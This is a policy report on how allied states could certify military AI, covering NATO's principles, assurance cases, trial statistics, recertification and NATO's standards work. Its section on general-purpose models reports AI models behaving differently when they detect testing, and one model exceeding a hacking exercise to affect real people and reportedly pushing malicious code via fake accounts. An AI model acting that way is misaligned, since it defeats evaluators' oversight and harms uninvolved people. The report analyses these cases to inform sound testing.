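# Certifying military AI systems across allied nations: self-certification, mutual recognition and inspection

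## What does it mean to certify a military AI system for use among allies?

Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a system, or the process that produced it, meets stated requirements under stated conditions. States have long certified aircraft and information-security products this way, but certifying military AI is a recent practice. In 2021 the members of NATO, which now has 32 member states, agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, and other groups of states have since endorsed similar declarations. Allies still have few ways to check whether a partner's system meets those principles. When NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, it acknowledged that it needed a better understanding of the testers, accreditors and certifiers available to it.

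Suppose A, B and C are allied states. State A builds an object-recognition module for a drone. This software draws a box around each object in the camera's video and labels it, for example as "lorry" or "armoured vehicle", with a confidence score. State B buys the module, installs it on its own drone and flies the drone on a coalition mission. A commander from state C, who has never dealt with A's developers, receives the marked-up video and has to decide whether to act on it.

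B needs to know which images A's developers trained the module on, how often it missed vehicles or mislabelled civilian ones in tests, and whether those tests resembled B's drone, camera and terrain. B also needs to know what happens when A sends an update. C's commander needs less information but must quickly learn how far to rely on a label in the current place and weather, which software version produced it, and whom to ask if it looks wrong. Much of this information concerns the conditions of use, meaning the tasks, environments, users and software version that the module's testing and certification covered.

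Several parties could supply the answers, but each has a limitation. A's developers know the module best but have the most to gain from a favourable report. B's testers can try it on their own drone but may never see the training data. A laboratory in a fourth state has less at stake, but it sees only what A agrees to show.

Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, has described a close real-world counterpart to C's problem. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Lynch asked an audience to imagine two allies whose AI models had learned from different national imagery, with different labelling conventions. The allies send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander, who has no agreed basis for choosing between them. Lynch proposed common standards for how states train and document models,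 how they attribute AI-enabled products, and what level of confidence is usable in which context.

### Why allies care

Combined operations are the most immediate reason for allies to certify military AI systems. Stanley-Lockman's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021) argued that if coalition partners believe one another's systems rest on different legal and ethical assumptions, their forces may be unable to work together and governments may become less willing to share risk. This was a forecast, made when few allies had published any position on military AI, and was not based on a record of failed missions. It is still plausible, because governments can withhold forces. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* makes the related point that domestic politics often limit what a coalition member contributes.

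Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges each state party to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to establish whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to acquisition as well as development, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted on its blog in 2016, extends it to off-the-shelf purchases. A's review would therefore not discharge B's duty. It is less clear whether B has this duty for a recognition module, because the treaty does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", as Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*.

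C also cannot assume that anyone has done a review. Buchan (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that fewer than 20 states are known to conduct them, though the Protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

C's own position is less clear. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists aid or assistance to foreign partners as one way a state can become responsible for what a partner does. Wentker (2022) describes the extent of partners' obligations concerning one another's conduct as a frequent issue in joint operations. If C's commander ordered a strike because of a wrong label, investigators would want to know what C could have learned about the module.

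Procurement gives allies a financial interest in certification. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that a buying state cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances about reliability, and needs either its own expertise or access to evaluators it trusts. This is expensive, especially if every buyer repeats the same tests. A certificate that B could rely on would save much of the work. A's industry would also benefit if A's test methods became the norm. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that whoever defines common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

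Public trust is also a stated aim. NATO's plan for autonomous systems lists public confidence in the alliance's responsible use of them as a goal. NATO's Data and AI Review Board, a body of national nominees whose tasks include a certification standard, has a similar aim. Because much of the evidence about a military system is secret, the public will mostly have to judge the body that issues a certificate rather than the system itself.

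### The six Principles of Responsible Use

NATO set out the principles in its 2021 AI strategy. They apply to every type of AI application that the allies or NATO develop or consider for deployment, at each stage of its life. The strategy describes them as a baseline that should help allied systems and forces work together, and it does not change existing national and international obligations. The last column below gives examples of what each principle could mean for A's module, but these are not NATO requirements.

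| Principle | What the allies committed themselves to | A possible requirement for the module |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and, where applicable, human rights law | Legal advisers receive the error rates for civilian objects and a list of the uses that A's reviewers considered |
| Responsibility and accountability | Apply appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | A named operator confirms a label before anyone acts on it, and the software logs the confirmation |
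| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks at NATO or national level | A keeps records of training data and software versions, and the operator can see which part of an image produced a label |
| Reliability | Give each application explicit, well-defined use cases, and test its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life | The module stays below a fixed rate of missed and false detections for listed vehicles, altitudes and weather, and A retests it after updates |
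| Governability | Use AI for its intended functions, with appropriate human-machine interaction, the ability to detect unintended consequences and the ability to switch a system off | The operator can overrule a label or turn off the module in flight |
| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets | A compares error rates across regions, seasons and types of civilian vehicle, and adds images where the data are thin |

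*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar translation for a system much like A's. Its authors work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In the paper's scenario, a submarine officer scans the sea through a periscope while software sorts vessels into military and civilian classes. One vessel is a whaling boat, a type apparently missing from the training data. The classifier gave it a score of 28% for "training ship", which the paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. In the scenario, the software warns the officer that the classification is inconclusive and displays a heat map of the pixels behind each score. The map for the military class highlights the harpoon on the bow. The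 officer recognises a fishing boat, and the submarine dives to avoid a collision.

In that design, traceability became a heat map and a log of the officer's clicks, governability became the power to overrule the software, and reliability became a warning when scores are close. An assessor could check for each of these features in an afternoon. But the image was picked to illustrate an argument, and a single image gives no error rate. A module could have all of these features and still mislabel boats far too often.

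The 2021 strategy singles out bias based on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. A module that recognises vehicles or ships is more likely to have gaps in its training images, such as a kind of civilian boat that is common in B's waters but absent from A's.

Two features of the principles complicate any certificate. First, they contain no thresholds, and words such as "appropriate" leave each ally to decide how much is enough. B and C could both endorse reliability but disagree about whether a system that misses 5% of vehicles satisfies it. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols for their suppliers, which would give a certifier something definite to check. Second, some of the principles concern people more than software. A can show that its module logs every confirmation, but whether B's operators read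 the screen before they click depends on B's training and orders, which a certificate for the module alone cannot cover.

### Testing, certifying, accrediting and authorising

People often use these four words loosely, but the differences matter to B and C. The usual reference is the vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It was written with trade in mind and fits defence imperfectly.

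A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. If A's laboratory runs the module on a set of labelled video frames and finds that it misses 4% of the vehicles, that figure is a test result. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, stress that testing does not include an attestation, the formal statement that an object meets its requirements. Somebody still has to review the result and decide whether it is good enough, since a 4% miss rate might be fine for counting parked lorries but unacceptable for warning a convoy, and then issue the statement.

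Certification is that further step. ISO reserves the word for statements by an independent third party and calls a supplier's own statement a "declaration", so "self-certification" is a misnomer by that definition. Defence usage is wider: the reliability principle, for example, provides for "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which could allow a state to certify its own system. B therefore has to check who issued a certificate before deciding how much to rely on it.

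NATO officials have avoided calling their planned "innovation badge" for counter-drone equipment a certification, because a formal certification would imply a slower process and a legally binding standard. They call it an assurance level from a trusted party. UK Defence Journal reports that the badge will rate a system from one to ten in each of several scenarios, such as convoy protection, and will apply to the configuration that the testers examined. Officials planned a first pilot for September 2026. A rating for each scenario would arguably give C's commander more information than a bare pass.

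Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out particular tasks. If an accreditor approves A's laboratory, B learns that the staff and methods are sound but learns nothing directly about the module. In NATO's security rules, the same word means clearance of the system itself. According to Mykolas Romeris University (2026), a system must satisfy NATO accreditation requirements before anyone deploys it within infrastructure that the alliance controls, in addition to any assessment for the EU market. "Security accreditation" is a clearer name for this clearance.

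Authorisation is the decision to use a system. It belongs to whoever answers for the operation, who can draw on a certificate but must still decide. Under a US Defense Department directive that Goussac and Boulanin describe, for example, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and fielding. Among allies, B may refuse to fly a certified module over a city because A tested it over farmland, and C's commander may accept B's video for surveillance but forbid its use in targeting.

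### Who does the assessing

Assessors are classified by their stake in the result. A first party supplies the object being assessed, a second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using it. Under ISO's definitions, a consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control counts as a first party.

A state that tests a military AI module can be a second party as its buyer and a first party as its supplier. When A's defence ministry tests a module it is buying from a contractor, it acts as a second party and has good reason to find faults before its own forces do. If the ministry also paid for the development and now wants to sell the module abroad, B would be right to treat the same test report as a supplier's document, because ISO counts investors in an object and its promoters as first parties. Third parties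 are scarce in an alliance because almost any ally might one day buy the module or depend on its output. A private laboratory may qualify if A does not control its work.

### Three arrangements

Allies can organise certification in three main ways, which differ in who holds the evidence, who decides whether it is sufficient and who else can check it.

Under self-certification, the state that builds or fields a system also decides whether it meets the shared principles. State A holds the test data and training records and issues the certificate, and no other state has a right to examine the evidence. A can decline to answer B's questions. Once B has fitted the module to its drone, B may certify the combination in the same way. C's commander then depends on two national statements, perhaps without any outside check.

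Mutual recognition is an agreement in which one state, B, accepts test results or certificates from another, A, without repeating the work. The evidence normally stays with A. If B accepts only the test results, it still decides for itself whether they are good enough. If B accepts the certificate, it adopts A's decision too. B typically checks the competence of A's certifying body, either through accreditation or through what Carnahan and Phelps describe as peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies evaluate one another. A third state benefits only if it has joined the agreement.

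An inspection regime gives people from outside the certifying state a right to check its systems, records or facilities. A still holds the evidence but must let outsiders see some of it. The agreement has to settle whether the inspectors issue the certificate themselves or report to the allies and leave the certificate to A. An inspection regime depends on this right of access, whereas ISO uses "inspection" to mean only the examination of an object, which A's own engineers could carry out.

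The three approaches can overlap. A could certify its own system, and B could recognise that certificate on condition that inspectors may visit A's laboratory every few years. NATO's plans for the innovation badge already combine approaches in this way. Six ranges, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands, are to test equipment by a common method so that other allies can use the results, and observers from the other ranges take part in each test.

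## What evidence can show that a system meets a principle?

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to produce evidence of how a system behaves and compare it with the principles. Defence ministries call this testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The six principles need different kinds of evidence. Testers can count how often A's module mislabels a lorry, for example, but they cannot determine by counting whether B uses the module lawfully.

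### What testers can measure, demonstrate or judge

Reliability is the easiest principle to measure. A's testers use images that are new to the module. They need at least two figures, the share of vehicles missed and the number of false alarms, because A can improve one by making the other worse. If A lowers the confidence score at which the module reports a vehicle, the module misses fewer vehicles but draws more boxes around rocks and sheds. The choice of images matters just as much. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by the US think tank CNAS of a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, recommends test conditions as close as possible to real operations, including harsh conditions and attempts by an adversary to deceive the system.

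The evidence for bias mitigation comes from the same counts, which the testers break down to show where the module performs worse. The principle sets no maximum difference, so whether A has done enough about a gap is a matter of judgement.

A can partly demonstrate traceability. An assessor could pick 20 labels from past flights and ask A to produce the software version, the training records and the operator's confirmation for each. Explainability is harder to show, because an explanation can be clear and still mislead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on a system too much. A better test would compare how many wrong labels operators catch with and without the explanation on the screen.

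Tests can also demonstrate governability only in part. Assessors can switch the module off in flight, feed it corrupted video or cut the radio link, and time the response. Even if the controls work, the assessors do not know whether a tired operator would use them in time. Richard and colleagues point to findings that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. They recommend measuring how often operators reject a system's recommendations and recording why. A's testers could also insert false labels into an exercise and count how many the operators catch.

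Whether a military AI system is lawful depends mostly on how it is used, though tests can inform the judgement. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) separates two rules of the law of armed conflict. The first, distinction, is the duty to tell military targets from civilian people and objects. Callahan, a former US soldier who works for the company Scale AI, says that for object recognition, compliance with this rule depends directly on the training and test data. The second, proportionality, requires a commander to weigh the expected military advantage of an attack against the likely harm to civilians, and no simple accuracy score can measure that balance.

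Even distinction is only partly testable. Callahan proposes testing systems on thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters use. This would show how often a system makes mistakes. But if the trucks are identical, an image can't show who is using them, and more images will not help. A lawyer would want to know what other information the commander must have before acting on the system's label.

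Evidence for responsibility comes from orders, training records and logs, but these may be missing. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and keeps no central record of AI use in these documents. Responsibility there is fairly clear on paper, but an outside assessor would have no central record showing whether the checks happen. Policy papers are a less dangerous use of AI than targeting, but the same gap could arise in targeting.

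### How an assurance case joins the evidence

Someone has to combine error counts, demonstrations and legal opinions into one decision. The usual tool is an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Engineers in aerospace, railways, car-making and healthcare already use assurance cases.

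An assurance case has three parts. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. For A's module, the top claim might be that version 2.1 is acceptable for warning convoy commanders of vehicles in open desert by day, provided that an operator confirms each label. Below it would sit narrower claims:

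- The module misses no more than 5% of listed vehicles in those conditions. The evidence is a set of test results.
- The operator can switch the module off at any point in the flight. The evidence is a series of demonstrations.
- Operators confirm labels with proper care. The evidence is their training record and their performance in exercises with false labels.
- The use is lawful. The evidence is a legal review that took account of the error rates for civilian vehicles.

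The argument deserves the closest reading. Suppose A tested the module with its own camera, and B's camera has a lower resolution. The test results are still correct, but they support the first claim only if A can explain why the difference does not matter. Richard and colleagues warn that claims that look sound and plenty of evidence can give an appearance of assurance when nobody has examined the link between them.

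This format appeals to allies mainly because B can accept some parts and replace others. B might rely on A's training records, repeat the image tests with its own camera and write its own legal review. The weakness is that A chooses the claims and writes the argument, and naturally presents the system favorably. B therefore needs reviewers who look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

### How many trials are enough?

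Some errors are serious enough that B will want them to be very rare. Suppose B requires the module to mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances as armoured vehicles, and A tests it on n ambulances and sees no such error. This result limits how high the error rate could plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero.

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

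(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

A needs about 3,000 trials without an error to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. With 300 error-free trials, A could claim only that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so A would then need roughly 4,700 trials to reach 1 in 1,000.

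Even a module that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. A module with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing is 74%. A therefore has a reason to repeat a failed test, which would undermine the result. A module with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. B should ask how many times A ran the test, as well as the result of the last run.

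The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a drone collects 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, and all of them may show the same ambulance from the same angle. If A's 3,000 frames come from 30 flights of 100 frames each, and the module tends to get a whole flight right or wrong together, A has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Under the standard correction for clustered samples, even a modest correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same flight reduces the 3,000 frames to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones. That raises the bound to about 1.1%, roughly ten times what a certificate would report if it treated the frames as independent.

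Simulation makes it easier to run more trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. The practices CNAS summarises include stating in advance when testers will use simulation and how they will check it against reality.

### What happens when the environment changes

A correct error rate can become misleading without any change to the module. Suppose that it errs on 1% of vehicles in desert and 10% in forest. If 90% of the vehicles in A's test were in desert and 10% in forest, the overall error rate is

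0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

B buys the module and flies mostly over forest, where 90% of the vehicles it sees are. B's error rate is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

B's rate is nearly five times the figure on A's certificate, although A measured accurately and the software is identical. If A had reported the two terrains separately, B could have worked out its own rate before buying. That would still not help with snow, because A has no figure for it. Such gaps are unavoidable. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treated it as certain that models in service would meet conditions missing from their training data.

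Reporting every condition separately takes many trials, because the 3/n calculation applies to each one. Five terrains, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 30 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in all of them would take about 3,000 error-free trials per combination, or 90,000 in total. In practice, A will test the most likely and most dangerous combinations and leave the others off the certificate.

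Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. They declare the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle is designed for, then choose test scenarios from that list. Richard and colleagues suggest that militaries could borrow this method, but note that military operations are harder to describe in advance and that an adversary is working against the system. An adversary who learns that the module is weak in forest can move there to raise B's error rate.

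A certificate therefore holds only for the conditions of use it covers. When B uses the module somewhere new, B needs new evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies. The experts whose practices CNAS summarises recommend that plans include a rigorous process for finding and correcting hazards before a system moves to a new operational context.

### Updates, retraining and recertification

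Testing for military aircraft traditionally had an end point. In the US Air Force process that a National Academies study describes, engineers first checked an aircraft against its specifications, then crews tried it in realistic missions, and testing ended with a declaration of full operational capability. The study concluded that this process was not suited to AI, because developers keep retraining models as conditions change.

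Retraining changes a model's numerical weights, which determine every label it produces, so the earlier error counts describe a different module. The new version may be better overall and still be worse for a particular ally. Suppose A retrains the module on forest images, and its error rate falls from 10% to 4% over forest but rises from 1% to 3% over desert. On the mostly forest flights described above, the overall error rate falls from 9.1% to 3.9%. For an ally that flies mostly over desert, it rises from 1.9% to 3.1%. The National Academies say that developers need to evaluate a retrained model under both the old and new conditions.

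Retraining may also happen far from A's laboratory. The National Academies expected that forward units with poor data links would probably have to retrain and retest some models in the field. Two drones that left the factory with the same certified module could then be running different versions of it.

A rule for recertification could list the changes that matter and state what follows from each. For A's module, it might look like this:

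| What changes | Why it affects the certificate | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, through retraining or any other means | The old error rates describe a different model | A repeats the tests for every listed condition, and B keeps the old version until A finishes |
| Other software, such as the display | The error rates may hold, but the controls or logs may not work | A repeats the switch-off and record checks and confirms that a fixed set of images still produces identical labels |
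| The camera, terrain, altitude or task | The certificate has no evidence for the new condition | A or B tests the new condition before relying on the module there |
| Errors in service: ten or more in 200 checked labels | The module is probably doing worse than its certified 1.9% | B suspends that use and informs A and the other allies |
| Time: 12 months since the last test | Vehicles, camouflage and tactics may have changed | A tests the module on recent images |

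The threshold of ten errors comes from the desert and forest example. B should expect about four errors in 200 labels at the certified rate of 1.9%, and about 18 if its flights have shifted mostly to forest. Assuming independent labels, a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of samples and would miss the shift to forest in about 1%. However, B would need to know what all 200 objects actually were, and it may not be able to find out in combat.

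A strict rule can delay urgent corrections. If A discovers that the module mistakes a new type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, B will want the correction immediately, but months of retesting could keep the worse version flying. The rule could let a named official approve an urgent update for a limited time and for certain missions. Richard and colleagues similarly propose that, where testers cannot remove uncertainty, evidence should have defined expiry conditions and somebody should be responsible for the remaining risk.

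### Process standards and product standards

Because product evidence lapses quickly, certifiers may prefer to examine how A works. A process standard covers how developers build and manage a system, for example how they label images, control versions and investigate errors. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which Callahan considers relevant to defence. A product standard sets a level of performance that the system must reach, such as missing no more than 5% of listed vehicles.

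A process certificate can remain valid through many updates, and A can obtain one without showing B any secret performance data. The certificate gives B reason to expect that A will notice and correct mistakes, but it does not give B an error rate. A well-run laboratory can still build a module that performs badly over forest.

Process requirements are also easier to agree on. Experts in rival states supported the 22 practices in the CNAS summary after nearly two years of discussion, and none of the practices sets a pass mark. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the US Defense Department. The department's main instructions on software and testing call for continuous, automated testing but are less specific about when an AI system's results are good enough, including how to set criteria for a system whose output varies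 or whose environment changes. Supplementary AI guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is more specific about metrics and operating conditions.

A product standard needs trustworthy test data as well as a number. If A's developers can train on the test images, a high score may show only that the module has memorised them. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Allies could keep a shared set of military images in the same way, though each would have to contribute images it might prefer to keep secret.

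B would want both kinds of standard for a module with one task. A pass mark suits reliability and some aspects of bias, while a process standard better covers traceability and responsibility, which depend more on records and habits.

### General-purpose models

These methods work best for a system with a narrow task, but a large language model can do many different tasks, such as summarising intelligence reports, writing software and comparing plans of attack. Developers can also turn it into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by calling other software. Richard and colleagues note that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched a capability called Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing.

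It is not obvious which inputs testers should sample. They normally divide the possible inputs into classes and assume that a few examples from each can represent the rest, rather than trying every input. Richard and colleagues show how this can fail with an agent that recommends where to send military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that is screening the main force an hour before the main force goes into action. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

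Repeated trials are also less informative for agents, because each step affects the next. Small variations can build up, so two runs from the same starting point can end in different plans. An agent with a memory may also behave differently over time, even without a software update. Only the error and time checks in the recertification rule above could catch this change.

Coalitions add a further difficulty because agents from several states may exchange summaries in ordinary language. Each agent's output could be sound on its own but rest on assumptions that contradict another agent's. Richard and colleagues report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Their overall argument is partly a forecast. They used public documents and a dozen interviews but ran no experiments, and classified test programmes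 may be further ahead than these sources show.

A general-purpose model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it detects an assessor, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the problem, and the 3/n bound will apply only to its behaviour under test.

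Good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret, as a recent incident shows. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an assessor who made only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. A certifier would need to know which, because only an improvement from better training would carry over into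 actual use.

The most detailed public evidence on what current methods can show comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued, in a report organised much like an assurance case, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

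This matters for certification because a conclusion based on a model's limited capability no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Greater access does not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests.

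Most military certificates would only need to address a narrower question. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims about an agent with a defined role, once the methods mature. For example, developers can place a separate checker between a model and the software it controls to block any action that breaks a written rule. If B's planning assistant may read supply databases but must never send orders, an assessor can try thousands of forbidden commands and confirm that the checker stops them, without establishing what the model intends. The assistant could still recommend a bad plan, so B would also have to test its advice on the kinds of operation where B plans to use it.

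## What has NATO agreed so far, and whom does it bind?

NATO's documents on AI use "NATO" to mean either the 32 member states or the NATO Enterprise, which is the organisation's own headquarters, agencies and commands. The Enterprise runs some shared systems, but most military equipment belongs to the states. In its 2025 plan for adopting new technology, NATO acknowledged that allies develop their capabilities "almost entirely" at national level. Rules that bind only the Enterprise therefore do not cover most allied AI.

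The 2021 AI strategy commits both groups to the six principles. The published version sets no deadline, requires no state to report on its progress and attaches no consequence to a breach. It also leaves State A free to certify its own module.

A few sentences put duties on NATO itself. It will carry out appropriate risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, and it will "operationalise" the principles, which means turning them into something project managers and testers can apply. NATO gave the second task to the Data and AI Review Board.

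### The Review Board and its certification standard

Defence ministers endorsed the Board's creation in October 2022. Each member state nominates one expert, who may come from government, academia, a company or civil society. At its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, the Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year. NATO (2023) said the standard would help companies and institutions check new AI and data projects against international law and the alliance's values. It would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability.

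The founding summary NATO published for the Board describes a process standard and sets out who would have to use it. A certificate would therefore cover A's methods but would not give B an error rate.

Inside the NATO Enterprise, the people who lead AI projects will "periodically complete self-assessments" against the principles. They know their projects best, but they also have the most interest in seeing them go ahead. The summary does not specify how often they must repeat the assessments, and it does not assign anyone else to check their answers. But the Board will collect information from these assessments and share it with the allies, so A, B and C may learn more about NATO's own systems than about one another's.

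NATO's own bodies must also comply with the certification standard, but only "once issued". Until then, they have self-assessments and the principles to work with. Allied states "may choose to use" the Board's tools. State A could ignore the standard completely without breaking any rule in the summary, but its general commitment to the principles would still stand.

The Board must ensure that its products do not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is sensible, because few states would volunteer for a standard that took years to satisfy. But NATO gave the Board no test for telling a necessary barrier from an unnecessary one. If the Board wanted developers to run 3,000 independent trials for every dangerous type of error, a ministry that wanted to adopt a system quickly could call the trials unnecessary. The Board would have little to cite in reply, because the principles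 contain no thresholds.

### Did NATO issue the standard?

On 28 November 2023 David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, still expected the Board to finish within weeks, C4ISRNET reported. There is no public sign that it did. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a slide presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, describes the Board's task of producing standards, assessments and toolkits but names no finished standard.

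The best evidence on whether the standard is complete comes from NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026. Its timeline records the Board's first meeting and the start of work on the standard, but no completion. The timeline is detailed enough to include the opening of a regional office in London, so it would probably also have included the completion of the alliance's first AI certification standard.

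No public text of the standard appears to exist, so its final form and its users, if any, are unknown. NATO may have finished it for internal use, or the Board may have put the material into other tools. Allied governments may have seen an internal version, but companies hoping to sell to them could not consult it, nor could citizens who wanted to know what a certificate meant. That would defeat part of the standard's purpose, because NATO announced it as a way to build trust among innovators and the public as well as military users.

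### What the 2024 strategy added

The 2021 strategy contained little about testing. It suggested that national AI test centres "could" support NATO's aims through the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), an agency NATO was then setting up to help start-ups develop defence technology. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the revised strategy of July 2024 was much firmer. The revised strategy called for the main elements of an alliance-wide "landscape" for TEVV and stated that these "will" use the test centres affiliated with DIANA.

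In context, NATO seems to have used "landscape" to mean a network of laboratories and test sites that allies could use, together with the skilled testers and certifiers to run them. DIANA had already expanded its network from 90 to 182 test centres in March 2024, but those centres serve start-ups working on many technologies, and it is unclear from the total how many of them can test AI.

Under the revised strategy, Allied test facilities also need to be able to determine whether people can use an AI application safely and in accordance with the principles. It is reasonable to expect a laboratory to assess reliability this way, but not lawfulness, which depends on how a commander uses the system.

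Finally, NATO would develop a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in testing and certification. States would not have to follow it. NATO set itself this task more than six months after the Board's standard was due, which suggests that the standard was either unfinished or too narrow to serve as the baseline.

### From processes to products

In June 2025, allied leaders meeting in The Hague endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, whose main aim is speed. Under the plan, allies should generally take no more than 24 months to go from identifying a need to putting a new product into service, with no more than 12 of those months spent on testing and integration. According to NATO's innovation page, one purpose of the plan is to create "NATO standards of approval that build trust".

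In the plan, the approval is the innovation badge, the assurance mark for tested equipment that NATO officials declined to call a certification. A product can earn the badge through trials at a test centre, a military exercise or a similar activity that shows how mature it is. Allies could then look up products that others have already tested and vetted for security. The badge concerns what a particular product can do, whereas the Board set out to assess how developers work.

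Much of the testing takes place at the Innovation Ranges, permanent sites where companies can test equipment in realistic conditions. The range at Sēlija in Latvia has been the most active. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, took part in its first campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026. ASDNews' *New NATO innovation range starts counterdrone technology testing Latvia* (2026) reports that the site allows fast, high-altitude flights by interceptor drones and open-air electronic warfare trials. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that the test method draws on a civilian European standard for counter-drone equipment, which NATO has been adapting with the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Latvia.

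The badge applies to one configuration, so frequent updates are a problem. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, told reporters that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. He said companies could return for a new test and badge whenever they changed a system, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). Latvia scheduled its 2026 campaigns two months apart. At the pace Palestini described, tactics would change about three or four times between campaigns. In May 2026 NATO was still negotiating with its members how much a system could change before it needed a new test.

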